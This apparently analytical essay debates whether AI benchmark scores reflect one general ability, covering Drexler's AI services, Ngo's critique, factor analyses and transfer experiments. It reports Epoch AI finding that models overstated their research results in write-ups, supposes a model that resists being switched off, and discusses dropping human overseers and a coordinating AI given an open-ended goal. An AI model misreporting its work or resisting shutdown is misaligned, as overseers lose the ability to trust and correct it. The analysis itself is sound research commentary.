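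How quickly a model learns matters for some arguments but not others. A model that can find flaws in software is just as useful to a hacker if it needed ten million examples to learn how. But if AI is to make discoveries in fields with little to practise on, how quickly it learns matters a lot.

Chollet has since become more interested in how to build general AI. According to The Decoder, by 2025 he believed that simply making models larger had reached its limits. But he also saw 2024 as a turning point, because developers had begun to build systems that adapt while they work on a problem. He compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. His company, Ndea, is trying to combine neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, with a search for small programs that solve a new problem exactly. The system would save useful pieces of these programs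 for reuse.

Chollet is cautious about what the progress so far means. In a 2025 remark that Willison quoted, he called the first version of ARC-AGI, his test of unfamiliar puzzles, the most basic assessment possible of the ability to reason about new problems. Failing it indicates a near-total inability to adapt, so passing shows only that a system has some ability to adapt.

### Drexler: capability without a single agent

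Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts much of what Kelly and Chollet reject. He thinks that AI could eventually do every human task, including all of AI research, and that this could lead to an intelligence explosion. No system would have to rewrite itself, because AI research consists of many separate jobs, such as designing chips, finding better training methods and building tests, which specialised systems could automate one at a time. Drexler cites Chollet's and Kelly's 2017 essays as examples of the scepticism and complacency that arise when people assume an explosion requires a self-improving agent.

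Drexler calls his alternative "comprehensive AI services". An AI service delivers a bounded result on a task, using limited time and resources. One service would develop new services, so the collection could keep extending itself to new tasks. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" means what "general" means in "artificial general intelligence", but without implying an agent.

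His favourite example is translation. Superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology would help a system translate any book well. But the system would still only take in text in one language and output text in another, and it would not need a plan to change the world.

Drexler also separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, he could still solve those problems. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that doesn't learn as it works. A fixed version is easier to test thoroughly before release than a system that keeps changing. Chollet would reserve the word "intelligence" for learning, while Drexler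 thinks competence is enough for most useful work.

In 2023, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that one broadly capable system would be too complex to build, and he acknowledged that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. But he noted that developers still adapt general models to particular roles, and he remained unpersuaded that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a group of task-focused ones.

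*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a sympathetic post from the same year, similarly criticizes the original report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One commenter on the post argued that all the copies of GPT-4 share the same memories and largely the same values, so they are already closer to a single agent than Drexler suggests. Another replied that GPT-4 is more general than earlier systems but not more unified, since its copies do not coordinate to pursue long-term goals.

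### Would agents win anyway?

Even if services are safer, agents might outcompete them. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes this argument against "tool AI", Holden Karnofsky's proposal for AI that gives people information and leaves the actions to them. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. Competitors who remove the overseer can go much faster. People also usually want results rather than advice, such as reaching their destination rather than getting excellent directions.

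Gwern adds that agents should be more intelligent than tools, because an AI that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent that has learned when to act can also choose only to answer questions, so in principle it can always do at least as well as a tool.

These arguments are stronger against Karnofsky's proposal than against Drexler's, since Drexler's services include agents such as self-driving cars. A self-driving car can operate without human approval at each junction and still have no goal beyond completing the trip. So competition might favour autonomous AI without favouring AI with open-ended goals.

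Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) responds to Drexler. Ngo agrees that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he thinks Drexler faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine well enough to compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks don't divide neatly into parts. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He doesn't see how separate services for understanding and writing would share that work. Humans also use mostly the same mental faculties for different tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to build them into one system, especially one that can pick up new tasks quickly.

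Ngo also doubts that a collection of services would stay bounded. Some service has to coordinate the others, and that service would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans. If one AI gives better strategic advice than a chief executive and other AIs carry it out, a company has little reason to keep the executive. The company might then give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and told Ngo he considered it more relevant than other threats.

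Single models now cover many tasks that Drexler expected separate systems to handle, which supports Ngo on one point. But the general factor adds little further support. If every AI company built a separate system for each benchmark, and richer companies built better systems across the board, the companies' scores would still show a strong general factor.

A correlation between scores is also not evidence about a model's goals. Two models could have identical scores on all of Zhu's benchmarks even if one stops when it finishes a task and the other would use the same skills to keep people from switching it off.

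## Where the benchmark evidence bears on the dispute

The general factor bears on whether one ability underlies many skills, whether people and machines belong on the same scale, and whether higher benchmark scores bring the abilities that risk arguments depend on, but it provides no evidence about a model's goals.

### Is the factor a cause or a summary?

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, spent decades arguing that Spearman's g might not exist as a single thing. In his model, a mind has N separate abilities, which vary independently from one test-taker to the next. Each test draws at random on a share p of them, and the score is their sum. If each ability has a variance of one, each test has a variance of pN. Two tests have p²N abilities in common on average, and only those add to the covariance. So

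correlation = p²N / pN = p

With 1,000 abilities and a share of 0.8, each test uses 800 abilities, and any two tests have about 640 in common. This gives a correlation of 640/800, or 0.8, even though the abilities are statistically independent of one another.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated a variant of this model in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), with 1,000 imaginary people and eleven tests. The tests drew on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which were common to all eleven. A single factor still accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard check gave no reason to add a second. Across 1,000 new simulations, a single factor accounted for 29% of the variance on average. Shalizi accepts that a single cause might exist, but thinks correlations between tests are no evidence for it.

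Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson let every ability contribute to any test, so his abilities are just general ability divided into parts. This objection seems stronger for AI than for people. Human test scores typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, so in Thomson's model each test would need about half of the abilities. Zhu found a mean correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks, so each benchmark would need about four fifths of them. It's hard to see how graduate science questions and banking workflows could overlap that much unless the abilities are very basic, such as keeping track of a long text. If nearly every task needs nearly all of the same basic abilities, it hardly matters whether we call them one ability or many.

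Tests that each measured only one ability could help settle the dispute, because the correlations between them should disappear if Thomson was right, but *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that such tests seem impossible to build.

AI benchmark scores could also correlate without the benchmarks sharing any abilities, because developers decide what to improve. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

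In Epoch AI's data, the first principal component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second component, which was borderline under parallel analysis, had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use and negative weights on tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

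Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. But the pattern is weak, and the analysis filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which could distort a small component.

If the correlation between abilities is contingent, they could still rise together for a long time, but only while developers kept funding each improvement. That would make a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in every ability less likely, unless AI took over the work of improving them.

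### Model size and specialisation

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so size might explain much of the factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a mean rank correlation of 0.64 between scores on 19 reasoning tasks from a leaderboard of open models. When Kearns subtracted the estimated effect of parameter count on each task's scores, the mean fell to 0.48, so most of the agreement remained after accounting for size.

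Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, that factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's preferred model includes size as a cause of ability and relates ability to scores by an S-shaped curve. In that model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But with the curve and without size, the figures were 41% and 37%, so the split doesn't show that size was behind the original factor.

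A common cause could also operate through model size. If bigger models have more of a single general ability, subtracting the effect of size also removes part of that ability's effect. Zhu's adjustment for release date has the same problem.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for signs that models are becoming more specialised. On five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released in the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers trying different approaches after they had all been scaling up the same one.

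Each of those groups contains only seven models, so one or two unusual releases could have caused much of the difference. Parallel analysis found a single factor in both groups. Krakauer also reports 64% for the next period, but this figure comes from four models and four benchmarks, too few to test. Zhu's 79% in July 2026 does not suggest a continuing decline, although Zhu used other benchmarks and a much wider range of models.

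### What happens when a model practises one skill

Experiments can distinguish the two readings better than correlations can. If one ability drives all the scores, improving it by training on mathematics should raise the other scores too. The same training should improve only mathematics scores if the abilities are separate.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating a larger model's worked solutions. The scores, in per cent, were:

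| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, but coding rose by 11 points in one and fell by 8 in the other. A single ability can't rise and fall at the same time, so it is hard to explain these results with one. Some of the gains may also have little to do with reasoning. Both copies jumped from 11% to between 65% and 69% on a test of planning, perhaps partly because they had learned the expected answer format.

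Reinforcement learning on one skill doesn't always improve others either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train the same Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on identical mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that this training mostly changes which strategies a model tries. They sampled 16 answers per question from the Qwen model before and after training, and the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Scores on another kind of problem rise if the strategies that training favours also work there, and fall if the problem needs a strategy that training has discouraged. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the earlier samples, though it may just have been too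 rare to appear in them.

Results from other experiments are just as mixed. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. Its score on that task rose by 14 points, and its scores for predicting the results of web searches, software work and calls to other tools rose by 5 to 12 points. But in *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on logic problems brought a model to about 97% on a logic test, while training on mathematics or science left it at around 30%. Performance on puzzles also improved substantially only with training on puzzles.

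Overall, these experiments favour the summary reading, though not the extreme version in which every skill is separate. But they cover only the training that developers add after pretraining, the usually much larger stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Epoch AI points out that pretraining once let language models overtake specialised systems on many tasks at the same time, which looks more like the deep world.

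Epoch AI proposes testing this further by checking whether scores on a benchmark unlike anything in the training data still follow the general factor. Outsiders rarely know what the training data contain, so they can't easily tell whether a benchmark meets that condition.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar attempt using three tests that psychologists give to people. In Raven's matrices, the player has to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. In a spatial memory test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens without searching the same box needlessly. In the Wisconsin card test, the player must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning.

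A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave the new tests to ten models, and the combined score on those tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks. But the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with that average. The picture version correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzle test, though only six models had scores on both.

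With so few models, a correlation of 0.09 could easily arise by chance even if the true figure were fairly high. If the result holds up in a larger sample, the factor would cover most of what these tests measure but miss some visual reasoning. A convincing version of the experiment would need dozens of models, and tests that researchers chose in advance and kept secret.

### Who is on the scale?

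A factor describes a particular group of test-takers, and adding a few others can change it completely. If five models score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a coding test and get the same scores on a chess test, the correlation is 1. Adding two specialists, one with 100 in coding and 0 in chess and the other with the reverse, lowers the correlation to about −0.11.

The mean on each test is still 50. For the original five models, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 4,000 on each test, and so do the products of each model's two deviations. Each specialist adds 2,500 to the squared deviations on each test, but adds 50 × (−50) = −2,500 to the products. So

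correlation = (4,000 − 5,000) / (4,000 + 5,000) = −0.11

Although the five original models haven't changed, the first principal component is now the difference between the two scores. It separates models that are better at coding from those that are better at chess, whereas before it separated strong models from weak ones.

Real benchmark tables such as Zhu's contain very few specialist models of this kind, so the general factor describes models that companies designed for a wide range of tasks.

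Looking at a narrower group can weaken the factor too. Suppose that a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with the general factor across all models, and you then consider only models whose general scores vary a quarter as much. If the rest of the variation in the benchmark stays the same, the correlation becomes

(0.8 × 0.25) / √(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.32

Here 0.36 is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor did not explain, and 0.04 is what remains of the share it did. This helps explain why the general score is a poor guide for choosing between competing current models. It might also account for some of the decline Krakauer found, if the later models were closer in ability.

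Claims about superhuman AI require placing people on the same scale as models, and people don't fit on it. Under the ECI's equation, a test-taker with more capability should do better on every benchmark. But most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI and score close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite, so a single capability score can't account for both results.

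Researchers who added nine groups of human test-takers to the ECI in September 2026 therefore replaced its single axis with four. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has a weight for each ability:

expected score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − difficulty)

Here σ is the ECI's S-shaped curve, with an added adjustment for lucky guesses. The axes roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks requiring a series of actions, and older question-answering tests. The best models were above every human group in science. On puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not experts. On long tasks, they were about level with a skilled generalist. The fourth axis gives no useful comparison because no current models had taken the older tests that define it.

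The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than the single-axis version, but its details are uncertain. Only 6% of the table's cells contain scores, about six per test-taker, and without further assumptions the calculation gave different axes on different runs. The researchers therefore had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, enough that some forecasts of when AI will overtake people shifted by years.

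Results on ARC-AGI also show how quickly a human lead can shrink. The Decoder described the benchmark's first two versions as effectively saturated by the time ARC-AGI-3 launched in 2026. The new version puts the player in an unfamiliar environment without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it tests whether an AI can explore, build a model of what it finds, choose goals and plan. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%.

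By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a score of 100% on the public demonstration games. The agent, Tycho, combines a model with software that can write and test a program simulating each game, and the run cost $2,986. Developers can study the public games in advance and design an agent to suit them, so the score doesn't show that a model alone can now do what people do. High scores on hidden games would be much better evidence.

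Kelly is right for now that people and AI models can't be placed in a single ranking. But a ranking would be possible again if models surpassed people on every axis, as in Felten's example of the baseball player. To find out how close models are to doing so, researchers would need to give the same broad set of tests to the same people and models, and include current models on the older tests.

### From scores to work and research

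The arguments about risk depend more on whether AI can carry out long projects and improve AI systems than on exam performance. Zhu successfully predicted scores on economically valuable tasks, which suggests that the factor extends to some practical work.

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a harder test. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

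This seriously challenges the view that models were only getting better at exams. Fable 5.2's apparently enormous lead could reflect only a modest difference in general score, because a modest increase in that score can double success on a hard benchmark. On an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a slope parameter of 1, going from 21% to 41% takes about one unit of capability, half as much as going from 50% to 88%.

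The increase is harder to interpret as evidence for a common cause, because general improvement might have made models better at freelance work, or developers might have trained them on many similar projects. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing models on kinds of work that developers had no reason to expect. Drexler could also point out that a freelance project is a bounded task, so an agent that completes it can still be an AI service.

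AI research matters more for an intelligence explosion, and the evidence there is weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They had already seen the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

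This fits Chollet's distinction between having skills and being able to acquire new ones. Freelance work often resembles work that people have done many times before, whereas a new training method is by definition something nobody has practised. But a single research problem is limited evidence, and the models that hadn't seen the answer were not the newest. The freelance results also changed so much within a year that the 2.5% success rate from late 2025 would have been a poor guide to 2026.

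Nor can we work out research ability from the general factor. Suppose that a coding benchmark and skill at AI research each correlate at 0.8 with the factor. The correlation between them could still be anywhere from 0.28 to 1:

0.8 × 0.8 ± √((1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.64)) = 0.64 ± 0.36

So a strong factor makes it likely that better coders are also better researchers, but leaves a lot of room for exceptions.

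A better test would give several generations of models many research problems that people solved only after the models' training data ended. If success rose along with the general score, Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have much better evidence that general progress extends to AI research. If it rose only after developers trained models on similar research problems, that would favour the contingent world. Each problem would be useful only briefly, because later models may learn the published solution in training.
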